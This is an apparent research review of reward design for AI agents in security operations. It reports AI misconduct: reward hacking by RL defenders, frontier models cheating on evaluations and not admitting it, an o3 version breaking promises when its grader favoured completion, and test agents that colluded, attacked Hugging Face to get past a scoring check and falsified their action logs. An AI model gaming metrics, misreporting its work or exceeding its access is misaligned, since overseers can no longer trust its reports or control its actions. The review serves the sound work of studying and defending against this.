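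The batches of 30 worked because the defender could buy inspections only in blocks of 60 and had trained only against attackers who sent alerts in blocks of the same size. The smaller batches made the defender spend more than it needed to, and once its budget ran out, the attacker used the remaining alerts to build up a backlog. After retraining against this strategy, the defender kept the wait below two hours 95% of the time, and the attacker found no new strategy that worked.

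The backlog was a reliable sign of trouble in this system because only inspections could reduce it. An agent rewarded for closing alerts could clear any number of them without reading them, so its metrics would improve while an attacker was flooding the system with alerts.

Flooding can even make a careful agent careless. Suppose *p* is 0.003 and the other values stay the same. The expected penalty for closing an alert is 1.5, so the agent scores higher by investigating. An attacker then doubles the volume with harmless alerts that the agent can't tell apart from the rest. This halves *p*, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.75, and the agent now scores higher by closing everything. It would make this switch if it kept learning after deployment or took the recent share of real attacks into account.

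Attackers can also evade a predictable agent without triggering extra alerts. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* that if a SOC always ranks alerts the same way, attackers can choose methods whose alerts it rarely investigates. An agent that closes every alert below a fixed threshold has the same weakness. Human teams are less predictable because analysts differ in what they find suspicious.

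Tong and colleagues address this by having the defender choose alerts partly at random. They train a defender and an attacker against each other, add each side's best new strategy to the pool, and repeat. The attacker knows the defender's probabilities but not which alerts it will pick next. This policy did better than the alternatives in tests on network intrusion and fraud. Its reward also avoids the main flaw in the triage model, because the defender is penalized for every attack it fails to investigate, even if no one would have discovered it later. The researchers could score it this way because they simulated the attacks and knew where each one was.

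## What trained defenders and other AI agents have done

In a simulated network, researchers always know which machines the attacker controls, so they can check whether an agent with a high reward is really defending the network. Earlier studies of trained defenders mostly reported only the reward, which isn't enough to detect reward hacking. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents on different rewards and scored them all by the number of machines the attacker compromised.

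### Five rewards in a simple network

Designers of cyber gyms usually write dense rewards, which give or deduct points for many states and actions at every step. Sparse rewards score only a few outcomes. A dense reward gives the agent more to learn from, but the designer has to decide how much each state and action counts, such as how many compromised machines are as bad as one unnecessary restore. If these weights are wrong, the agent may learn the wrong priorities.

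Yawning Titan, the simpler of the two gyms, simulated a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker struck in 90% of steps, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine to a clean state or place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and order of moves, the researchers trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each one on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

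Gyms normally count compromised machines at the end of each step. Suppose the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender restores one before the step ends. The usual count is two, but the researchers' ground-truth score uses the highest count reached during the step, which is three. The difference matters on a real network because an attacker may need only a short time on a machine to steal a password.

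| Reward | Points at each step | Compromised machines (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, and small charges for most actions | 6.21 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

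The averages combine all five network sizes and three orders of moves. In two-machine networks, the averages ranged from 0.60 to 1.19, so the choice of reward made little difference. In 50-machine networks, the attacker held an average of 6.6 machines against the best sparse reward and 16.1 against the better dense one. The same two sparse rewards also performed best when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different RL algorithm.

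When the attacker moved first in the 50-machine network, all 25 agents trained on each of the two best rewards learned the optimal strategy, which was to restore a machine at every step. None of the agents trained on dense rewards learned it. The strategy's ground-truth score was 0.9 because the attacker took a machine in 90% of steps, but the usual count would have been zero because the attacker lost each machine immediately.

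Constantly restoring machines would badly disrupt work in a real office. Hicks and colleagues warned that an agent trained without simulated users has no reason to avoid this, although in this case nine out of ten restores had an attack to undo. The agents were also much weaker when they couldn't predict who would move first. Under that condition, even agents trained with the best reward left an average of 18 out of 50 machines compromised.

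### Failing to learn and learning the wrong thing

The agents trained on dense rewards did badly even by their own reward, so their poor results came from a failure to learn, not from reward hacking. When the attacker moved first, agents on the complex dense reward averaged −658 points per episode. They would have lost only 50 points by restoring a machine at every step, with a penalty of half a point each time.

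The sparse negative reward failed differently, because its agents could score well without a clever trick. In the same setting, they averaged 0.0 points, the best possible result, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 machines. The reward deducted a point only when the attacker held every machine, so the agents lost no points when it held all but one.

Bates and colleagues also point out that an agent whose reward scores only failure has less to learn from as it improves, because it encounters the penalty less often. This supports the earlier prediction about triage agents that lose points only when someone discovers a missed attack.

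The researchers also tested whether the successful rewards worked only because they were positive. In a 10-machine network, they changed the reward from +1 for a clean network and 0 otherwise to 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The agents did about as well as before, so what the reward measured mattered more than whether its values were positive.

### A harder network with a server to protect

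The second gym, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of a widely used simulator called CAGE 2. It has 13 machines in three zones. The attacker starts among employees' machines, moves on to the enterprise machines, and from there tries to disrupt a key server. The defender has 145 possible actions.

MiniCAGE's standard dense reward deducts 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the key server, 1 for a compromised enterprise machine, 0.1 for a compromised employee machine, and 1 for each restore. Bates and colleagues compared it with three sparse rewards, again with 25 training runs each. In the table, the rows below the second show counts per 100-step episode.

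| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard dense | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines (average) | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2.77 |
| Compromised machines (worst 5% of results) | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 3.64 |
| Disruptions of the key server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 4.93 |
| Privilege escalations on the key server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 | 11.55 |
| Privilege escalations on enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 | 2.25 |
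| Privilege escalations on employee machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 | 1.07 |
| Restores | 66 | 75 | 86 | 29 |

A privilege escalation gives the attacker an administrator's powers over a machine. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward mostly confined escalations to employee machines, where they are least useful to the attacker. On other machines, the attacker averaged 1.6 escalations per episode, compared with 29.9 against defenders trained with the standard reward.

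The sparse positive reward had only a small advantage on average, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, 1.29 and 1.41, overlapped slightly. The attacker also disrupted the key server about nine times as often as under the standard reward, and the worst 5% of results were clearly worse. The standard reward is probably the better choice if the server controls a power station, but the sparse positive reward looks better if the main concern is an intruder moving through the company's data.

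Bates and colleagues suggest two explanations for the bad tail. The sparse agents may not have explored enough in training, which more tuning could fix. Or the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker there, a strategy they consider untenable on a real network. In the second case, the standard reward would have taught its agents to protect the server, whose loss carried the largest penalty, by giving up machines the designers also wanted to keep safe.

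They also attribute the sparse agents' low average on the standard reward to server disruptions, but the disruptions they counted would account for only a small part of it. At 10 points each, 0.25 extra disruptions per episode would cost 2.5 points, while the gap between sparse positive and standard agents is 38 points. They also don't explain why the positive-negative reward, which penalises disruptions, led to more of them than the positive reward, which doesn't.

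Agents trained with the sparse positive reward, which had no penalty for restores, used fewer restores than the standard agents, which lost a point for each one. This goes against the prediction that agents overuse any action that carries no penalty. The sparse-reward agents restored mainly employee machines, which stopped the attacker early, while the standard agents used most of their restores on enterprise machines.

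### When a language model writes the reward

Designers can also ask a language model to set the rewards and penalties. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the Cyberwheel simulator and the reward that human experts had written for it. The defender protected 15 machines and could place a decoy, remove a decoy or do nothing.

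The experts' reward function subtracted 20 points for each decoy. When the researchers asked for a more proactive defender, the model changed this to a 20-point bonus and added a penalty for doing nothing. The researchers then asked for a version that still penalized decoys, and the model set the penalty at 5 points.

The researchers ran 50 test episodes for each combination and measured how many steps the attacker took to do damage. In 95% of episodes, the attacker needed more than the number shown here.

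| Reward for placing a decoy | Standard attacker | "Stealthy" attacker | "Aggressive" attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (human experts) | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| +20 (language model) | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| −5 (language model, revised) | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Against the standard attacker, the defender that earned points for decoys placed far more of them, but the attacker did damage sooner. The scoring explains this, because the defender lost 50 points when this attacker did damage and earned more than that by placing three decoys. An agent that earned points for opening tickets could likewise make up for a missed attack by opening more of them.

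This is still weak evidence of reward hacking. The revised version gave no reward for decoys and did just as badly against the standard attacker, so the bonus may not have been the cause. With 50 episodes, each number in the table also depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

The attackers' names are misleading too. All three followed the same script, and only the points assigned to their actions differed. The researchers recommend switching to a different defender when a stealthy or aggressive attacker appears, but they didn't test the defenders against attackers who behaved differently.

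### Alerts dismissed without a metric to game

Language-model agents can neglect alerts even when nobody rewards them for it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, researchers from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs, and decided whether to dismiss the alert or pass it to a person. All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1.

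The five standard methods wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. The simplest method, a single pass with at most three searches, performed best. The method that wrote questions to check its own verdict and then revised it performed worst, though it used more than six times as much text per alert.

Searching for longer often made the agents more likely to dismiss an attack. With one method, agents chose each search based on the previous result. They escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. They seem to have treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when they may only have searched for the wrong thing.

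The reviews that made the agents less accurate had a similar weakness. With one method, agents reversed 95 of their verdicts on review, 74 of them without finding any new records, so they were mostly reinterpreting evidence they already had.

The researchers' own system, which has a separate challenger and judge, reduced wrong dismissals to 3.1%. The system is also told that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, and that an empty search does not prove an alert harmless.

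The new instructions may account for much of the full system's performance. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, a single agent with these instructions caught 92.6% of them, the same share as the full system. The full system raised fewer false alarms but used more than five times as much text. The single agent also had the full system's method of recording evidence, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

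The 3.1% figure should be treated with some caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The other five came from network service scans and privilege escalation, and the system missed four of them. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a SOC would worry more about missing an attacker who has gained administrator privileges than missing one who is probing a website. The system did better in a second scenario that included password cracking and data theft, missing one of 20 attack alerts.

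The detection rate also varied widely with the choice of model. In the smaller test, the same system caught 92.6% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, 61.1% with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, and 9.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

All of these are errors rather than reward hacking, since nobody had trained the agents to close alerts or improve a metric. A manager couldn't tell the two apart from a chart of closures, but they need different remedies. Better instructions and searches can correct an error, but if training has rewarded an agent for closing alerts, a more careful prompt has to counteract what the agent learned.

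### Changing what the agent expects the grader to reward

One way to separate the two is to change what an agent expects its score to depend on. If its behaviour changes to match, it is at least partly pursuing the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved at different points in its RL training and had received no safety training.

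The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
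|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding tests that used trivial preferences, such as the type of quotation marks, although its strength varied.

They used invented documents because a capable model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before, which may have been a side effect of all the documents discussing honesty.

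This is good evidence that RL can make a model more sensitive to its grader, even if nobody intends it. It doesn't show how sensitive a finished product would be, since developers normally add safety training. The worry for a SOC is that an agent told to investigate carefully may have learned that its score depends on speed.

### Cheating in tests of general-purpose agents

Several organisations have measured how often current models cheat. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026. The tracker tests each model in 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

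OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Because the rates differ so much, a SOC should test the model it plans to use rather than rely on a general claim about whether AI agents cheat.

Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An analyst does something similar by wiping a compromised machine to close the ticket and never finding out how the attacker got in.

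The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden code within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested broke the rules at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the detection software may have missed some cheating.

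More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. When AISI asked the models what they had done, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A manager therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own closure notes to find out whether it investigated properly.

Cheating can distort a score considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions.

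Under the stricter instructions, models also cheated differently, searching the web less for published answers and probing the test system more. A SOC that forbids one shortcut should therefore check whether its agent has switched to another.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent passes by breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

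METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the behaviour of about 1,200 AI agents. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its investigators and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents given these tasks started looking for other ways to pass, found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with others. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concludes that they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

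By then the agents could already produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any code they had obtained improperly. They attacked another company largely to get around this check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not built.

The agents also researched how to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. So they cooperated most on tasks they had little chance of passing honestly. A SOC agent with a response target it cannot meet could be in a similar position.

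The case weakens the prediction that a SOC agent should rarely learn to edit timestamps or logs if it lacks permission to do so, because these agents gained access that nobody had given them. Withholding permissions is a good safeguard only if the agent can't get around the restriction, and an agent with strong hacking skills might.

The incident is not evidence that a triage agent is likely to do the same. The agents involved were a small minority of those launched, and they had been assigned to break into software. They were also taking a test, so the incident doesn't show what their training had rewarded. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and its investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training.

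### No documented case in a working SOC

None of these studies documents an agent gaming its closure rate or response time in everyday use at a SOC. The trained defenders worked in simulators, the triage agents had nothing to gain from improving a metric, and the agents that cheated were mostly taking tests of general or offensive skills.

This is only weak evidence that SOC agents don't game their metrics. A wrong closure by an agent is as hard to find as one by an analyst, and an outsider who found one couldn't tell whether the agent was gaming a metric without knowing how the vendor trained it. Vendors have little reason to publish wrong closures or training details.

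Højmark and colleagues' method could help fill the gap. A vendor could train one copy of its agent on documents about a grader that rewards closures, train another on documents about a grader that penalises missed attacks, and give both the same planted attacks. If the first copy dismissed many more of them, the agent would be responding to the metric. Detecting a rise in wrong closures from 20% to 30% would take about 290 planted attack alerts per copy, the same number as for human analysts. The most expensive triage method cost $0.109 per alert, so the 580 investigations would cost about $63, plus the cost of training the copies and creating the attacks.

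## Whether the proposed measures can train an agent

A measure can be good for judging a team and still be a poor training objective. A manager can learn a lot from two red-team exercises a year, partly because the analysts already know their job is to catch attackers. An agent trained only by RL has to learn that from its reward, which takes far more scored decisions. Bates and colleagues trained each defender of their 50-machine network for 2.5 million steps. A training measure therefore has to produce scores often and cheaply, and those scores have to stay meaningful when the agent is trained to maximize them.

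### Rewarding attacks caught

The NCSC's test is whether a SOC detects and responds to attacks in time. The simplest reward based on it would deduct points for each missed attack, but those penalties become rarer as the agent improves. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an agent that misses half the attacks receives one penalty per 20,000 alerts. When it misses only 2%, it receives one per 500,000, which leaves it very little to learn from.

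The best rewards in Bates and colleagues' experiments avoided this by giving a point whenever the whole network was clean, so better agents earned points more often. That kind of reward doesn't transfer to a queue of real alerts. The simulated attacker attacked in 90% of steps, whereas NCSA recorded eleven successful attacks in five years. An agent that earned a point for every day without a missed attack could close every alert and still earn the point on more than 99% of days.

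Scoring the agent also requires knowing which machines the attacker controlled. A simulator has this information but a real SOC doesn't, and Bates and colleagues intend their ground-truth score for training and evaluation, not live use. Hicks and colleagues warn against a related mistake, "magic" observations, in which the simulator gives the agent information that no monitoring tool could reliably report, such as whether a machine is compromised. The designer can use this information to calculate the reward but should hide it from the agent.

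A developer could therefore reward an agent for catching attacks in a simulator and then deploy it without further training, but how well its skills would carry over is uncertain. A research programme at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tried to move a defender from a simulator to a real system, and Hicks and colleagues report some success after considerable engineering work.

### Planting attacks among the alerts

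Planted attacks give a real queue some of the certainty of a simulator. In the earlier triage model, the expected charge for closing an alert unread (*p* × *d* × *L*) was 0.5, less than the cost of 1 for investigating it. Now suppose one further alert in 1,000 (*q*) is a planted attack whose wrong closure always costs the full penalty *L* of 5,000 points. The charge becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* + *q* × *L* = 0.5 + 5 = 5.5

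The agent now scores higher by investigating. The charge is close to the organisation's own expected loss of 5 per alert, so the agent would be about as careful as the organisation wants. The penalty for missing a planted attack is immediate, so discounting doesn't reduce it.

This fails if the agent can tell planted alerts from real ones. If it recognises nine in ten of the planted alerts, the penalty for closing any other alert falls to 1, no more than the penalty for investigating it. If it recognises all of them, the penalty returns to 0.5, even though the agent scores perfectly on the planted attacks. Language models can often recognise a test from small details that its designers overlooked. For example, SAIBERSOC's planted traffic left no trace on the supposed victim, and an agent could check for such traces.

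*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes one way to look for such clues. Canale simulated a company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 26 types of attack, and tested whether incidental features revealed the attacks. Identifiers such as machine names did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), and timing did a little better (0.63). A SOC could run the same check on its planted alerts.

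Canale also came close to testing planted attacks as a training signal. Canale first trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on alerts with the correct answers attached (supervised training), then trained it further with RL. Because every attack was simulated, the reward could penalise every wrong closure immediately. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to a person for review and nothing for sending a harmless alert. It also earned smaller rewards for citing the right evidence.

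Canale left ten attack types out of the training data and repeated the RL stage six times.

| Training | Harmless alerts closed | Attack alerts closed, familiar types | Attack alerts closed, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 89% | 11% | 36% |
| Supervised, one pass, then RL | 94–99% | 14–34% | 43–86% |
| Supervised, two passes | 89% | 2% | 13% |

RL increased closures of every kind. A manager who looked only at closures would have preferred the RL versions, even though a second supervised pass produced a much safer model. In a separate experiment that trained the model on all the attack types, RL cut wrong closures from 27% to 16%, but Canale ran that experiment only once.

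The reward may explain the result. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4, but few SOCs would want to close an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack. Canale considers this explanation consistent with the results but could not test it directly, because the model's stated confidence was the same for every answer.

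The obvious remedy, a penalty five times larger, lowers the threshold to about 15%, but the results were mixed. In two runs, the model closed 43% and 70% of the unseen attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty.

Canale attributes this partly to the training method, GRPO, which generates several answers to the same alert and scores each one relative to the others. Suppose four of eight answers close an attack and four send it for review. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, each closure scores −1 and each review +1, whether the original penalty was 1 point or 5. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that alert. In each run, the model learned from only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers.

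Planting attacks is still promising, but this experiment suggests that the agent may learn little about attack types that nobody plants. Developers should reserve some types for testing only and check that their training method preserves the size of the penalty.

### A ceiling on missed attacks

A developer can cap the share of attack alerts the agent may close, instead of choosing a penalty for each missed attack. The agent then closes as many alerts as it can within that limit. Ndichu and colleagues say the tolerable false-negative rate in production is typically below 2%, and recommend comparing systems by how much they shorten the queue at a fixed rate such as this.

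One standard method is to maximise

share of alerts closed − λ × (false-negative rate − 0.02)

and to adjust the weight λ during training. It rises while the agent misses more than 2% of attack alerts and falls towards zero when the agent misses fewer. The developer doesn't have to guess the cost of a missed attack, but does have to measure the false-negative rate.

Real attacks are too rare for a SOC to measure the agent's miss rate from them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the SOC would need the agent to catch all of 149 independent attack alerts, or 235 out of 236. Seven of NCSA's eleven attacks raised relevant alerts, so at one alert per attack, collecting 149 would take about a century. If one in every thousand of NCSA's alerts came from a planted attack, collecting 149 would take eleven days. The planted attacks would have to differ, because 149 copies of one attack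 would show only whether the agent can catch that attack.

An overall ceiling can also hide a serious weakness. In an earlier test, a triage system missed 3.1% of the 225 attack alerts, including four of the five that didn't come from website scanning. Those four are only 1.8% of the total, so they would fit under a 2% ceiling. Separate ceilings for each type of attack would expose the problem, but each would need its own set of tests.

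Whether the ceiling applies to alerts or to whole attacks also matters. In Canale's complete system, Google's Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but every attack still reached the analysts' queue through at least one other alert. Canale therefore recommends counting lost attacks, which is closer to what the organisation cares about.

Ghifiardi and Rachman used production alerts to test a different limit, under which no more than 10% of the alerts selected for escalation could be harmless. Their trained policy met this limit perfectly while selecting up to about 11,000 alerts. But the test set contained 37,205 threats, so the policy left out at least 70% of them. A limit on false alarms protects analysts' time but doesn't prevent missed attacks. Neither study trained an agent under a limit on missed attacks.

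### The cost of disruption

An agent rewarded only for security gains nothing by avoiding disruption to legitimate users, so its reward should fall when it interrupts their work. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulating those users with realistic traffic, including odd but harmless behaviour.

When a simulator has no users, the amount of disruption an agent causes depends on arbitrary details such as who moves first. Bates and colleagues' agents, trained with a sparse positive reward, learned to restore a machine at every step when the attacker moved first. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys in 99 of every 100 steps and almost never restored anything. On a real network, the two policies would affect staff very differently, but the reward did not account for those effects.

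Setting the penalties is difficult too. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents a training environment in which a language model responds to an incident. The model reads logs, emails and alerts while a simulated attacker moves from a phishing email towards stealing data, and it has 15 steps in which to isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap. Each step deducts 0.1 points.

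Barnes penalised wrong actions because an agent that lost little by making mistakes would learn to contain things indiscriminately. But with these numbers, an action raises the agent's expected reward if it has more than a 40% chance of being correct. Once the agent reaches the cap, a 10% chance is enough.

Barnes gave four models that were current in January 2026 the same 40 incidents, without training them on this reward.

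| Model | Average reward | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 39% |

Sonnet 4.5 made wrong containments in the fewest incidents and received the lowest reward. The low reward is partly fair, because Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents. But GPT-5.2 took at least one harmful action in 33 incidents and still received the second-highest reward. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so Barnes concludes that they lacked restraint rather than the ability to detect attacks.

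In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained Qwen3-4B on the parts of this reward. The trained model took a correct containment action in 47.5% of incidents and a wrong one in 70%. Barnes doesn't consider this a clear improvement on Sonnet 4.5.

A penalty based on the working time users lose might be better than a flat one, which treats isolating one person's laptop the same as isolating a file server that 300 people need. Isolating the laptop for an hour would then carry a penalty of one hour, and isolating the server for an hour would carry a penalty of 300.

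### Sparse or engineered rewards

Adding a penalty for every kind of harm leads back to dense, carefully engineered rewards, which the specialists at the November 2025 workshop generally advised against. Hicks and colleagues recommend justifying every part of a reward by the defensive goal and checking whether the reward treats very different events as equivalent, such as restoring an employee's machine and restoring an operational server. They prefer to reward a few outcomes that clearly match the goal and that the agent can reach in training.

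They also warn that a high average reward doesn't prove that the reward was well designed. Developers should train several agents from different random starting points and report how much the results vary. Developers should then use the simulator's records to see which machines the attacker reached, what kind of attack it used to reach them, and where the defender was most active.

The standard reward in the CAGE 2 simulator shows how engineered rewards can go wrong, because its penalties look reasonable separately but together train an agent to tolerate infected employee machines. Restoring one of these machines carries the same penalty as leaving it infected for ten steps, so an agent loses less by ignoring an infection for nine steps than by cleaning it. Bates and colleagues think this is why agents trained on that reward seldom restored employee machines, even though the attacker has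 to pass through them to reach the key server.

The argument for engineered rewards is that some machines matter more than others, and the standard reward did protect the key server better. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards worked well partly because every episode began with a clean network. If a simulated network always had one infected machine that the agent could not clean, the agent would never earn the point. Hicks and colleagues suggest starting with small networks and enlarging them as the agent improves, which may help it find the reward but doesn't solve this problem.

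There is a possible compromise. A designer can add a bonus at each step of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ scores how good a state of the network is, *s* is the state before the step, *s*′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points as the network improves and loses them when it gets worse, so it can't profit by letting an attacker in and removing them again. The bonus gives more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. Bates and colleagues say it is still an open question whether designers can build such a bonus when the defender sees only part of the network.

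Two of the three researchers behind the reward experiments also helped run the workshop, so its advice isn't independent confirmation of their results. The experiments are still fairly strong evidence. A sparse reward seems the better starting point for network defence, with an extra term if one server is far more important than the rest. For triage, a sparse reward would be of little use without planted attacks.

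### Keeping the agent away from its own measurements

None of these objectives is reliable if the agent can change the figures behind them. The detection system should set an alert's severity and record when the alert fired, and the isolation tool should record when a machine went offline. A person should approve changes to detection rules. The SOC should also store the list of planted attacks where the agent can't reach it, which may be difficult if the agent has the hacking skills seen in the attack on Hugging Face.

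Barnes applies the same principle by scoring the containment actions an agent carries out and ignoring the agent's own account of them. Ndichu and colleagues call for audit logs that nobody can alter and for system-enforced limits on automation.

Canale tested a limit of this kind. The detection software gives each alert a risk score before the language model sees it. Alerts that score 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if it states at least 90% confidence that they are harmless. In three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. The language model, Gemini 4, missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

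The confidence rule is weaker because it relies on a number the model generates. The small models that Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 every time, as their training examples had, so the rule never stopped them. One of them lost 15 of the 25 attacks. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict.

These limits also reduce the damage when an attacker misleads the model. In another of Canale's tests, the attacker could write a cover story into fields such as a program's command line and revise it after seeing the verdict. Within eight attempts, the attacker got a smaller Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept open. With limits on what the model could close, the figure was 30%.

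A fixed limit can't help with attacks that the detection software misses. Canale's system detected 113 of the 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned for, but only 14 of the 81 others.

Ghifiardi and Rachman suggest testing whether past verdicts have influenced a SOC's alert categories by checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule. None of these studies compared agents that could edit their own records with agents that couldn't, so the case for full separation rests mostly on reasoning.

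### Human review of closures

Human reviewers could check the agent's closures and supply the reward, but a sample of ordinary closures contains too few serious mistakes to train on. Their feedback would be more useful for teaching the agent to follow the steps of an investigation.

Reviewers also disagree. Ghifiardi and Rachman asked four analysts to judge sets of alerts without knowing how the researchers had selected them. On the baseline set, the analysts agreed no more than chance would predict, and between 14% and 80% of each analyst's escalations were recorded threats. Ndichu and colleagues warn that tired analysts can pass their biases on to a model through their verdicts, and that a model trained on analysts' preferences may learn to exploit them. One system in their survey learns from feedback when to hand an alert to a person. It handed over 37% fewer alerts, but the feedback was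 simulated and the baselines were not disclosed.

Review is probably more valuable as a check before the agent acts, although it slows the response. Canale compared human review with automatic action in simulation. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day. When the system acted on the model's verdicts automatically, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and needed six reviews a day, but two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. A chart of response times would show the automatic version to be three times faster, even though it contained only about half as many attacks.
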